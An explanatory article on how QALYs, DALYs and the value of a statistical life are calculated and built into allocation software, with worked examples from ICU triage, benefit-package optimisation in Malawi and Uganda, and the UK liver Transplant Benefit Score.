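# QALYs, DALYs and the value of a statistical life in health-care allocation algorithms

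## What are QALYs, DALYs and the value of a statistical life, and how are they calculated?

Economists use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) and the value of a statistical life (VSL) to measure gains and losses in health. QALYs are years of life multiplied by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death. A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. The VSL is the amount of money people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Governments and health services use these measures to decide which medicines to pay for, which diseases cause the most harm and which safety rules are worth their cost.

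Software now ranks patients for organs, intensive care, care programmes and insurance coverage. Some of it uses QALYs, DALYs, the value of a statistical life, or a simpler measure such as expected cost or life-years gained (expected survival with a treatment minus expected survival without it, not adjusted for quality of life). Many of these systems do not use QALYs. Readers need to know how each measure works to tell which one a system uses and what it leaves out.

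The three measures were developed for different purposes. The QALY dates from the 1970s. *Health economics and health preference concepts to orthopedics practitioners* traces it to studies of chronic kidney failure, and Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, describe its early use as an index of the quality of health care. The first proposal to use it for comparing the value of treatments came in 1977. The DALY appeared in 1993, in the World Bank's *World Development Report*, as a measure of how much health the world loses to each disease. The VSL is used to appraise safety and pollution rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave a range of values for it in its first economic guidance, in 1983.

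### The QALY

To count the QALYs in a stretch of life, an analyst multiplies the time in each state of health by the quality weight of that state and adds up the products:

QALYs = (years in state A × weight of A) + (years in state B × weight of B) + …

A treatment's benefit is the QALYs that patients can expect with it minus the QALYs they can expect under the comparator, which is usually current care. In an invented example, a patient would live four years at a weight of 0.5 with current care, which makes 2 QALYs, and six years at 0.75 with a new treatment, which makes 4.5. The gain is 2.5 QALYs. One of these comes from better health during the four years the patient would have lived anyway (4 × 0.25), and the other 1.5 come from the two added years (2 × 0.75). An analyst who counted only added life-years would record a gain of two and miss the improvement in the first four years.

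The result also depends on the time horizon, the period over which the calculation counts benefits. If the analyst stops counting at five years, the treatment yields 3.75 QALYs against 2, and the gain falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

The weights usually come from a questionnaire. One of the most widely used is the EQ-5D, developed by the EuroQol Group, a research network that first met in 1987, according to Harvard's data repository. Patients describe their own health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, each dimension has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles. Someone with slight problems walking, moderate pain and no other problems has the profile 21131.

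A profile only describes health, so a value set is needed to convert it into a weight. NICE, the body that appraises medicines for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, describes a value set as a mathematical model built from the public's views about what matters in health.

Researchers commonly collect those views with the time trade-off method. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks the respondent to compare ten years in that state with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that length is T years, the weight of the state is T ÷ 10, as *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* sets out. A respondent who finds seven years in full health as good as ten years in the state gives the state a weight of 0.7.

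People consider some health states worse than being dead, and no positive number of healthy years is small enough to be equivalent to time in those states. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, planned to handle this by adding a "lead time". The respondent compares T years in full health with ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state. The weight is (T − 10) ÷ 10, where T is the number of years that makes the two options equally good. If six healthy years seem as good as the whole twenty, the weight is −0.4, and the lowest possible weight is −1.

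*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) draws on 2023 interviews in which 1,200 adults each valued ten health states. The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 possible states, and a regression model estimated the rest. The worst state has a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the UK set from the 1990s. Anxiety or depression and the loss of usual activities carry more weight than in that earlier set.

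NICE adopted the new set in August 2026. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a piece for the British drug industry's association, reports that treatments that lengthen life tend to look more cost-effective under the new set, and treatments that only improve quality of life tend to look less so. The association has an interest in the matter, but it checked this against 71 past appraisals, changing only the weights.

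Multiplying time by a weight reflects people's preferences only under certain conditions, which Pliskin and colleagues worked out and Turner and colleagues list. The weight of a health state must not depend on how long the state lasts. People must be willing to give up the same share of their remaining life for a given improvement, whether they have ten years left or forty. They must also be neutral about risk, so that one extra year for certain is as good as an even chance of two years or none. Risk neutrality is the easiest condition to test, and studies consistently find that people depart from it. Expected QALYs may therefore rank uncertain treatments differently than the patients who face them would. Adding QALYs across people, as is usual, also involves the value judgement that a QALY counts the same whoever gains it and however they gain it.

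Calculating the QALYs gained from a cure also requires an estimate of patients' health without the disease. Turner and colleagues cite life expectancies at birth in England of 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women. Weighting each year by the average health of people of that age reduces these figures to 68.21 and 68.24, which removes nearly all of the women's advantage. An analyst who assumes that a cured 75-year-old returns to a weight of 1 will overstate the cure's benefit.

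### The DALY

The DALY counts losses, so its scale runs the other way. A disability weight of 0 means no loss of health and a weight of 1 means a loss equivalent to death. The total for a disease has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the deaths at each age multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at that age. Years lived with disability are the number of people with the condition multiplied by its disability weight. For an illness that lasts less than a year, the analyst also multiplies by its duration as a fraction of a year.

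Suppose that in one year a disease kills ten people aged 60, who could each otherwise have expected to live 28 more years. Those deaths account for 280 years of life lost. Another 1,000 people live with the disease throughout the year, at a disability weight of 0.2, which adds 200 years lived with disability. The total burden is 480 DALYs. A programme that halved the deaths and reduced the number of people living with the disease to 750 would leave 140 + 150 = 290 DALYs and avert 190.

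The remaining life expectancy used in the calculation is partly a choice. The Global Burden of Disease study, which produces the best-known DALY estimates, uses the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country for each age, so a death at 60 counts as the same loss in a poor country as in a rich one. Analysts evaluating a particular programme often use local life expectancy instead, so their totals are not comparable with the global ones.

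Disability weights have a more troubled history than quality weights. In 1993 a panel of public health experts assigned them to six broad classes of disability. For the 1996 revision, a small group of health professionals answered "person trade-off" questions, such as comparing extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people with a disabling condition. This method drew heavy criticism, and since its 2010 round the study has surveyed the general public using a simpler question.

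*The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which uses the 2021 round, describes the procedure. Respondents read lay descriptions of two people's health, each no more than 35 words long, and say which person is healthier. An even split implies that the two states are about equally severe, and the more respondents agree, the further apart the states are in severity. Probit regression, a statistical method, uses the proportion of respondents choosing each person to place the health states on a line.

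However, that line has no fixed ends, so the researchers tie it to 0 and 1 by asking some respondents to compare a programme that saves lives with one that prevents a number of cases of illness. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, a study in four European countries, also tried a purely statistical way to fix the scale. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) used a method of that kind with 3,994 Dutch respondents in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*.

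Disability weights can differ between countries. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* asked each of 37,318 people to make 15 paired comparisons. The resulting weights ranged from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck. They correlated highly with the global weights but differed from them by more than a factor of two for 55 of the 226 health states in both sets. People in different countries may therefore rank conditions similarly, while the DALY total for a particular condition doubles or halves depending on which survey supplies the weights.

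The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* treats the DALY as the reverse of the QALY in a simple illustration. A person with a spinal cord injury expects to live 30 more years at a quality weight of 0.4, which makes 12 QALYs. The same life carries a burden of 0.6 × 30 = 18 DALYs. The arithmetic is right on its own assumptions, but in practice the measures differ in two ways. First, if the reference table gave a person of that age 40 more years, the early death would add another 10 DALYs, which the count of 12 QALYs does not show. Second, a disability weight is not simply one minus a quality weight. Since 2010, the surveys behind disability weights have asked people only who is healthier, whereas quality weights reflect which lives people would prefer. When researchers in Belgium mapped EQ-5D weights onto disability weights, the order was preserved but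 the relation was not linear.

Richer countries mostly use QALYs because they can afford to survey their own populations. DALYs are common in global health because they use a single set of weights, so each country doesn't have to run its own survey.

### Costs, thresholds and discounting

Neither QALYs nor DALYs contain any money. To decide whether a treatment is worth paying for, analysts set its health gain against its cost, and the usual summary is the cost-effectiveness ratio:

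Cost-effectiveness ratio = added cost ÷ QALYs gained (or DALYs averted)

If the invented treatment above costs £50,000 more than current care and gains 2.5 QALYs, its ratio is £20,000 per QALY. A payer compares this with its cost-effectiveness threshold, the most it will normally spend to gain one QALY or avert one DALY; NICE (2025) announced a rise in its standard range to between £25,000 and £35,000. In the simplest form the rule is:

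Fund the treatment if its cost-effectiveness ratio ≤ the threshold

The same comparison can take the form of a single sum, the net monetary benefit:

Net monetary benefit = (health gained × threshold) − added cost

At a threshold of £30,000, the treatment's net monetary benefit is (2.5 × £30,000) − £50,000 = £25,000. At £15,000, it would be −£12,500. For a treatment that improves health, the net monetary benefit is positive exactly when the ratio is below the threshold, so both measures lead to the same conclusion. Net monetary benefit is more convenient for a computer because it ranks any number of options on one scale. However, it also builds the threshold into every result, which a user who sees only the final figure may not notice.

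Costs often fall today while the health arrives years later. Analysts deal with this by discounting, which shrinks future amounts to a present value:

Present value = future amount ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

At a discount rate of 3% a year, which international guidelines commonly recommend, a QALY gained in 20 years counts as 0.55 of a QALY today. If the analyst credits each year's health at the end of the year, discounting reduces the treatment's gain from 2.5 QALYs to about 2.2. With the whole cost due at the start, the cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to roughly £22,700.

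Few economists object to discounting costs, but there is less agreement on whether to discount health, and at what rate. National guidelines range from about 1.5% to 5%. One argument for discounting costs and health at the same rate is the Keeler-Cretin paradox: if costs are discounted faster than health, almost any programme looks like better value the longer it is postponed. Some economists doubt that this matters much in practice, since payers don't really face a choice of postponing everything. In 2021, the World Health Organization recommended reporting results both with health discounted at 3% and with health undiscounted. Since its 2010 round, the Global Burden of Disease study has calculated DALYs without discounting or giving different weights to years lived at different ages.

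### The value of a statistical life

The VSL starts from money. As the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out the method, the analyst takes what people would pay for a reduction in risk and divides it by the size of the reduction:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death

Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of death this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example with the same result, in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000.

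The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, and it holds only for small risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $10 million, and most such people could not raise $10 million to avoid certain death. EPA says the VSL does not show what anyone would pay to save a particular person. It proposed the name "value of mortality risk reduction" because the usual term gives the impression of a price on individual lives.

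The evidence comes from choices in which people trade money against danger. Economists study the extra pay in riskier jobs and purchases such as smoke detectors, and they ask people directly in surveys. In the method that EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2017) describes, analysts add up small reductions in risk across everyone whom a rule affects. A rule that cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for two million people saves 20 statistical lives a year, and at $10 million each that benefit is worth $200 million. The analyst sets this against the cost of compliance. (EPA itself stopped putting money values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone in 2026, as Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, explains.)

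Other US departments use similar figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, compared with $9.1 million for a base year of 2012. For the Department of Health and Human Services, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. The high estimate is more than three times the low one, so an analysis that reports only the central estimate leaves out considerable uncertainty.

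Some policies add a few months or years of life, and for these analysts want a value per year. The value of a statistical life-year spreads the VSL over the years that a typical person has left:

Value of a statistical life-year = VSL ÷ discounted remaining life-years

Kearsley uses a person of 40, the average age in the underlying studies, who can expect 40.7 more years. Discounted at 3%, these count as 23.1 years, and dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per year. At 7% they count as 13.7 years, and the value per year rises to $1.03 million. A higher discount rate raises the value per year because the same total is divided by fewer discounted years. Dividing the $14.1 million by the person's remaining QALYs instead of years (19.5 QALYs at 3%) gives $726,000 per QALY.

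### From populations to single patients

All three measures describe groups. The VSL is estimated from small risks spread over many people, DALYs add up the losses of a whole population, and the quality weight in a QALY is usually an average over survey respondents. According to *Health economics and health preference concepts to orthopedics practitioners*, the QALY "has not been designed for decision making for a single patient", although analysts have sometimes used it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that cost-effectiveness analysis fits most naturally in institutional policy rather than at the bedside, but notes that doctors who withhold a treatment as not worth its cost are making a rough calculation of the same kind.

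When NICE appraises a drug, it compares the drug with current care for everyone who has the condition, so it doesn't need a forecast for each patient. To rank patients for a donor organ, however, the designer of an allocation score (the number software uses to put patients in order) has to predict how long each person would live with and without the organ. The designer must also either attach a quality weight to each person's health or count life-years alone. Even if errors cancel out over thousands of patients, they can still place an individual too low in the ranking. Someone also has to decide that a larger expected gain is a good reason to treat one person before another, because the formulas above don't establish this.

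The measures also differ in whether they can be used to rank individuals. EPA's guidance applies one VSL to everyone, regardless of age or income, so every patient's death counts as the same loss and no patient ranks above another. If the designer uses a value per life-year instead, a patient who stands to gain twenty years counts four times as much as one who stands to gain five, before discounting.

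## How does a measure of life's value become part of an algorithm?

A designer of software that ranks patients has to choose what quantity to rank them by and how to use it in the calculation. Either choice can change who gets treatment first. Doctors and patients can't easily see these choices, because the software may show them only a score or an ordered list.

Some software uses QALYs or DALYs directly. The clearest examples are models that help governments decide which treatments to offer. Other systems count life-years or chances of survival without weighting them for quality of life, as the UK's score for allocating donor livers does. Still others use a measurable proxy, such as a patient's predicted cost in place of medical need.

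Counting life-years gives the same result as counting QALYs with every quality weight set to 1, so a designer who leaves out the weight is still making a judgment about quality of life. Counting lives saved also treats all survivors as if they had the same number of years left.

### Three patients and one bed

Suppose three patients need the only free bed in an intensive care unit, and each will die soon without it. A is 30, has a 0.5 chance of surviving with the bed, and would then live 40 years at a quality weight of 0.9. B is 70, has a 0.7 chance, and would live 12 years at 0.8. C is 35 and uses a wheelchair, has a 0.6 chance, and would live 35 years at 0.5.

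| Quantity | Calculation | A | B | C | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | chance | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | B |
| Expected life-years | chance × years | 20 | 8.4 | 21 | C |
| Expected QALYs | chance × years × weight | 18 | 6.7 | 10.5 | A |
| Expected life-years, counting five years at most | chance × 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | B |

The patients are the same in every row, and each comes first in at least one. C ranks first on life-years but loses the bed on QALYs solely because of the 0.5 weight. With the other figures unchanged, C would need a weight above about 0.86 (18 ÷ 21) to get the bed.

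The last row counts only the first five years. All three patients would live at least that long if they survive, so the cap removes the differences in life expectancy and leaves only the chance of survival. B comes first at any horizon up to 14 years, and C at any longer one. A designer may pick five years simply because the follow-up data end there, but the choice still determines whether B or C comes first. Discounting future years at 3% changes neither the life-year order nor the QALY order here.

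### Where the measure enters the calculation

In the table, each quantity is an objective, the total that the software is designed to maximize. A measure is easiest to find in the objective, because the designer has to write it down as a formula.

In many systems the measure enters earlier, when the designer picks the outcome that a model learns to predict. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a common sequence in which a model first estimates how much each person would benefit from a resource, and a second step uses those estimates to divide the resource up. In the paper's version, one setting in the second step controls the balance between maximizing total benefit and spreading it more evenly across groups, so the same predictions can lead to different allocations.

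The choice of outcome also limits what the second step can take into account. If past records show only whether patients died within a year, the model will predict the chance of dying within a year. A ranking based on that prediction cannot distinguish a patient who would otherwise have lived two more years from one who would have lived forty, and the code contains no explicit value of life.

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study software that ranks people by predicted risk and serves those at highest risk first until the places run out. They measure success by the number of people served who really had the condition, giving each the same weight. This measure can still have uneven effects if one group has better records than another, because the software can then identify more of that group's high-risk members. In a simulation with places for 1%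 of the population, the group with the more informative predictions received a large majority of the places.

In a points score, the measure appears as a weight. Suppose the hospital gives each patient one point for each percentage point of survival chance, plus w points for each year they would live. With w at 0.25, B comes first with 73 points, ahead of C with 69 and A with 60. With w at 1, C comes first with 95. With w at 3, A comes first with 170. Whoever sets w decides how many percentage points of survival chance a year of life is worth, although w may look like a technical scaling factor.

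A cut-off removes people or treatments before any ranking begins. If the unit refused everyone with a survival chance below 0.55, it would exclude A, and a rule that then maximised QALYs would give the bed to C.

Cost-effectiveness cut-offs can also be used to accept services automatically. *From implicit to explicit* (Surgey, Abou Jaoude and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kyrgyzstan reviewed 424 health services for possible coverage by its state insurance. It accepted 86 automatically, either because the health system cannot work without them or because they cost less than $100 per DALY averted. Working groups had to discuss the other 338.

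### Choosing a country's health services by DALYs averted

Some models for designing a health benefits package, the list of services that a government undertakes to provide free or at low cost, explicitly use the DALY as their objective. Malawi shows why a country might want such a model. It spent just under $40 per person a year on health between 2012 and 2021 (Rao, Nkhoma and colleagues, 2024, *Using economic analysis to inform health resource allocation*). Its 2004 and 2011 packages promised more than the budget could pay for, so some listed services were unavailable in practice.

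Mohan, Walker and Sengooba (2023), in *Supporting the revision of the health benefits package in Uganda*, set the problem out as a linear programme. This is a method for finding the largest possible total when the total and all the limits on it are simple sums. The objective is:

Maximise Σᵢ xᵢ nᵢ vᵢ

The main limits are:

Σᵢ xᵢ nᵢ cᵢ ≤ B

Σᵢ xᵢ nᵢ lᵢⱼ ≤ Lⱼ, for each type of health worker j

0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, for each service i

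The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is the share of eligible patients who receive service i, which is what the software solves for.
- nᵢ is the number of patients eligible for the service.
- vᵢ is the net DALYs averted per patient.
- cᵢ is the cost of drugs and supplies per patient, and B is the year's budget for them.
- lᵢⱼ is the time that workers of type j spend on each patient, and Lⱼ is all the time such workers have.

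Two further limits apply to services that affect each other. One prevents the plan from counting the same patients twice for treatments that serve the same purpose. The other caps the number of people who can receive a follow-up service at the number who received the service it depends on.

The word "net" in the objective matters, because it brings in the cost-effectiveness threshold:

Net DALYs averted = DALYs averted − (full cost ÷ threshold)

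A treatment's net gain is the health it produces minus the health that the same money would have produced elsewhere in the health service. At a threshold of $61 per DALY, a treatment that costs $12.20 per patient uses money that could have averted 0.2 DALYs elsewhere. If it averts 0.7 DALYs, its net gain is 0.5 DALYs averted. Dividing the net monetary benefit by the threshold gives the same figure, because the threshold converts money into health. A higher threshold favors expensive services, so an analyst can change the recommended package without changing any medical evidence.

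An invented example with two treatments shows how the limits work. The government has $100,000 for drugs.

| | Treatment X | Treatment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Drug cost per patient | $10 | $20 |
| Nurse time per patient | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Net DALYs averted per patient | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If money is the only limit, X is the better buy because it averts more DALYs per dollar. The best plan is to give X to all 6,000 eligible patients for $60,000 and spend the remaining $40,000 on Y for 2,000 patients. This plan averts 3,000 + 1,600 = 4,600 net DALYs.

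That plan needs 3,400 hours of nurses' time. If the country has only 2,000 hours, the best plan treats 2,500 patients with X and 3,750 with Y, which uses all the money and hours and averts 4,250 net DALYs. The shortage of nurses favours Y because it averts four DALYs per nurse hour, compared with one for X. The plan covers only 42% of the patients who need X and has no rule for choosing them.

The same calculation shows where extra money would do the most good. Another $1,000 for drugs would avert 37.5 net DALYs. If a nurse hour costs $2, the same $1,000 would buy 500 hours and avert 125 net DALYs.

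An analyst can also keep the limits and replace the measure. The nutrition model in *Optimal allocation of antenatal and young child nutrition interventions* lets the analyst choose which health quantity to maximise or minimise. In *Constrained optimization*, Montgomery, Scudder and colleagues (2025) chose lives saved when they looked for the best set of services for mothers and newborns in Galmudug, a state in Somalia. With 1,450 health workers and $435,000, their best package would avert 15% of the 4,132 deaths projected for 2024. Their objective counts a mother's death and a newborn's equally, whereas DALYs would have given the newborn's death more weight because a newborn loses more years of expected life.

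### What the models recommended in Uganda and Malawi

Mohan and colleagues started with 275 services that Uganda might provide and found enough data to include 125. The best package contained 45 of them and averted 26.7 million net DALYs. Pharmacists and nutrition officers ran out of time when the plan had used only 60% of the drug budget. When nurses could take over these workers' tasks, the package grew to 73 services and averted 32 million net DALYs.

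These totals depend on strong assumptions. The model treats the cost and effect of each service as independent of most other services, and it assumes that doubling coverage doubles both. Uganda had no data on how long each service takes, so the researchers mostly used Malawi's. The package could not include services without enough evidence, even if they might work well.

For Malawi's plan for 2023 to 2030, a similar programme started with 141 services. Rao and colleagues report the results under three sets of limits:

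| Limits | Services in the package | Net DALYs averted |
|---|---|---|
| Drug budget and staff time | 39 | 51.7 million |
| Drug budget only | 59 | 55.1 million |
| Drug budget and donors' conditions | 66 | 53.4 million |

The 66-service package averts fewer DALYs than the 59-service one because donors tie some money to particular programmes, so it cannot be spent where it would do the most good. In the 39-service package, the time of doctors and clinical officers (trained clinicians who are not doctors) ran out first, leaving some of the drug budget and other workers' time unused. Spending an extra $1,000 on their time would avert more than 275 net DALYs, at a cost of about $3.60 per DALY.

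This low figure applies only to the next few hours of doctors' and clinical officers' time, because another shortage soon becomes the limit, so it doesn't justify spending every spare dollar on them. *Health impacts of expanding the health workforce across cadres* (She, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested larger changes with a simulation of Malawi's population and health system from 2025 to 2034. Spending the whole yearly increase in the staff budget on clinical staff led to 3.3% more DALYs than keeping the present split between types of worker. The best split found gave about 60% of the increase to clinical staff, 25% to pharmacy staff and most of the rest to nurses and midwives, and it led to 4.1% fewer DALYs. The linear programme had therefore correctly identified clinical staff as scarce, but it couldn't show how many more to hire.

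### Whether governments adopted the results

Malawi has used these calculations as advice. For its 2017 package, it applied a cut-off of $61 per DALY averted instead of a linear programme. Twea, Revill and colleagues report in *Malawi’s Universal Health Coverage Country Translation Process* that the ministry considered 258 services but had complete data for only 71, of which 52 passed. After consultation, the package contained 97 services. A working group had added other criteria, including fairness to disadvantaged groups, links between services, and whether a donor was already paying. *Supporting the development of a health benefits package in Malawi*, which sets out the method, describes it as a way to "support rather than prescribe decisions".

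The consultation changed the outcome for treatments for high blood pressure and depression. Both are on the final list, although they had a negative net benefit at $61 per DALY in the example that Rao and colleagues give. The cut-off was also uncertain. The ministry derived it from two earlier sets of estimates, which ranged from $24 to $37 and from $3 to $116, whereas its 2011 package had accepted services below $150.

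The linear programme had a similar role in the plan for 2023 to 2030. After it produced a list, participants scored services on severity of illness, effectiveness, poverty reduction, vulnerable groups and level of care. Officials, funders, partner organisations and civil society groups then met to agree on the package. *Revision of Malawi's Health Benefits Package*, by Connolly, Mohan and colleagues, reports that the final package had 115 services, compared with 39 in the programme's main solution. Even the agreed list does not fully determine what patients receive. Twea and colleagues found that clinics continued to deliver services outside the 2017 package, partly because they could use the same centrally bought supplies for services inside and outside it.

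Mohan and colleagues likewise say that their results for Uganda are "not meant to be prescriptive". Their software lets an analyst mark a service as compulsory, which puts it in the package regardless of its cost-effectiveness. The analyst can then solve for the best use of the remaining resources.

In Kyrgyzstan, the working groups' discussions left 182 high-priority services, which would cost about $54 per person a year, not counting staff, but the government had $19. The groups then cut the list to 66 services, which would still cost slightly too much and would avert 7.6 million DALYs instead of 10.1 million. Surgey and colleagues call the shorter list politically unacceptable, because it left out care for conditions such as diabetes, tuberculosis and HIV. Ministries have been reviewing the options since November 2025.

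### Would following the model have saved more health?

*A new approach to Health Benefits Package design* (Molaro, Mohan and colleagues, 2024) compared the linear programme's package for Malawi with the one the government adopted. It simulated people falling ill, seeking care and competing for health workers' time from 2023 to 2042. The linear programme's priorities led to about 8% fewer DALYs than having no priorities. The adopted package led to about as many DALYs as having no priorities, because it excluded few treatments and did not rank the ones it included.

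The model's package did best over twenty years, but it had a serious flaw. It left out HIV treatment because the most recent study available at the time, already outdated, had found the treatment poor value. In the simulation, HIV then spread and caused more illness and death. The package led to more DALYs than having no priorities over the first three years, and was at best about equal over five. Its advantage came later, from better control of chest infections, malaria, tuberculosis and measles, so a government that judged the packages after three years would have rejected it.

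The researchers also tested a simpler rule that gave priority to children aged five or under, pregnant women and people with diagnosed HIV or tuberculosis, whatever treatment they needed. This rule led to 5% fewer DALYs over the twenty years and did better throughout than setting no priorities. A clinic could follow it without calculating DALYs, which the researchers used only to judge the results.

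These comparisons assume that clinic staff cannot shorten appointments or take over each other's tasks. They are better evidence about which priorities help than about the exact percentages.

The budget can also change faster than the package of services. Donors paid an average of 55% of Malawi's health spending between 2017 and 2022. MacPherson, Nliwasa and Choko (2025), in *Reductions in development assistance for health funding threaten decades of progress*, report cuts of more than 83% to the US Agency for International Development's budget, which was $42.4 billion in 2023. When a government loses money, scaling back every service does not always produce the best smaller package. In the two-treatment example, if the drug budget falls from $100,000 to $60,000, the number of patients who should receive Y falls from 3,750 to 1,250, but the number who should receive X rises from 2,500 to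 3,500.

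## How does the UK liver algorithm turn life-years into a queue?

The UK ranks most adults waiting for a liver by how many days of life a transplant would probably add over the next five years. This figure, the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), has set the order of offers since March 2018 for livers from donors after brain death, meaning people whom doctors have declared dead by brain-stem tests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of the public body that runs organ allocation, describes the score as utility minus need:

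TBS = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both predictions stop at five years, so the TBS measures only the life-years gained within that period, expressed in days. It has no quality weight, so a day at work counts the same as a day spent too ill to get off the sofa.

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose a recipient mainly by need. A working group set up in 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day of registration. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the designers used past registrations to simulate ranking patients nationally by need alone, by utility alone, and by the difference between the two.

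| Patient | Expected days without a transplant | Expected days with this liver | TBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 900 | 800 |
| Q | 900 | 1,650 | 750 |
| R | 300 | 1,400 | 1,100 |

Ranking by need puts P first, because P will die soonest, while ranking by utility puts Q first, because Q will do best after a transplant. The TBS puts R first. The designers chose the TBS after comparing deaths on the waiting list and total years of life in the simulations.

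### How the software predicts survival

Each half of the score comes from a Cox model, a standard statistical method for predicting the time until an event. The analyst estimates a baseline curve, S₀(t), which gives the share of reference patients still alive on day t. Each characteristic of a particular patient then multiplies the risk of death by a factor called a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 doubles the risk throughout, and a ratio of 0.5 halves it. If h is the product of all the patient's ratios, then:

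Share alive on day t: S(t) = S₀(t)^h

Expected survival = area under S(t) from day 0 to day 1,826, the end of the fifth year

Suppose a patient without a transplant faces a constant death rate of 0.5 a year. Expected survival within the five years is 671 days. A blood result that doubled the risk would cut this to 363 days. If the same result did not change expected survival after a transplant, the patient's TBS would rise by 308.

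NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines survival for each model. In the model without a transplant, survival runs from registration until the patient dies or leaves the list because their condition has deteriorated, so such a removal counts as a death. In the model with a transplant, survival ends when the recipient dies or the new liver fails, whichever comes first. Both models have separate versions for patients with liver cancer.

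The first model is harder to estimate. People leave the waiting list when they receive a liver, and under the old system the sickest usually received one first. Ending their follow-up at that point without a correction would make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting. They could do less about the shortage of long-term data, since few people are still on the list after two years.

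The current policy lists 16 characteristics of the recipient and 6 of the donor:

| Group | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| All recipients | Age, disease group, year of registration, inpatient status, previous abdominal surgery, fluid in the abdomen, kidney support |
| All recipients, from blood tests | Creatinine, bilirubin, clotting time (INR), sodium, albumin |
| Recipients with liver cancer only | Hepatitis C, highest level of a tumour marker (AFP), size of the largest tumour, number of tumours |
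| Donor | Age, cause of death, diabetes, type of donor, blood-group compatibility with the recipient, whether the liver meets the criteria for splitting |

None of these records pain, itching, exhaustion or the ability to work. The calculation includes the donor's characteristics, so every patient gets a new score for each liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains that centres have to send in new test results regularly, or the software will rank a patient on out-of-date information.

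### From a score to an offer

Some patients come before anyone with a TBS. They include super-urgent patients, children with a liver tumour called hepatoblastoma, and people who need an intestine, heart or lung as well as a liver. If surgeons can split the liver, children and small adults get the first chance at the left part. When a liver reaches the ordinary adult list, the software works through these steps:

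1. It picks one of two lists at random. The main list, for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, has a 90% chance, and the list for "variant syndromes" has a 10% chance.
2. On the main list, it removes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg and applies the blood-group rules.
3. It ranks the remaining patients by TBS, calculated to five decimal places.
4. The transplant service offers the liver to the first patient's centre, which has 45 minutes to respond. If the centre declines, the offer moves down the list.

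The blood-group rules can override the score. Group O livers go to group O patients first, then to groups B and AB, and then to group A. A group O patient with a low TBS therefore comes ahead of a group A patient with a high one.

Variant syndromes are conditions that can justify a transplant even though the usual measures of severity miss them, such as itching severe enough to prevent sleep. A score based only on survival would give many of these patients little priority, so they queue by waiting time instead. The 10% chance reflects their share of new registrations. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, found that 491 of 4,910 livers (exactly 10%) had gone to the variant-syndrome list.

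Being first in the queue does not guarantee a transplant, because the surgeon can refuse a liver that seems unsuitable for the patient. Half of the patients with named offers had two or fewer, but one had 34. Over the ninety months, the TBS directly determined the order of offers for 2,389 of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors, a little over a third. Many of the others used livers from donors after circulatory death, whose hearts had stopped. The service offers those livers to a centre, and the centre chooses the recipient.

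### Did fewer people die waiting?

Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplantation did not get worse. People who had designed the scheme helped evaluate it, and the evaluation compared two periods rather than two groups treated at the same time. But it did measure the outcomes that the working group had set out to improve.

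The longer record is more mixed. The NHS Blood and Transplant review gives a range across yearly groups of patients:

| Died, or left the list because of deterioration | Before the scheme | After the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of listing | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
| Within two years of listing | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

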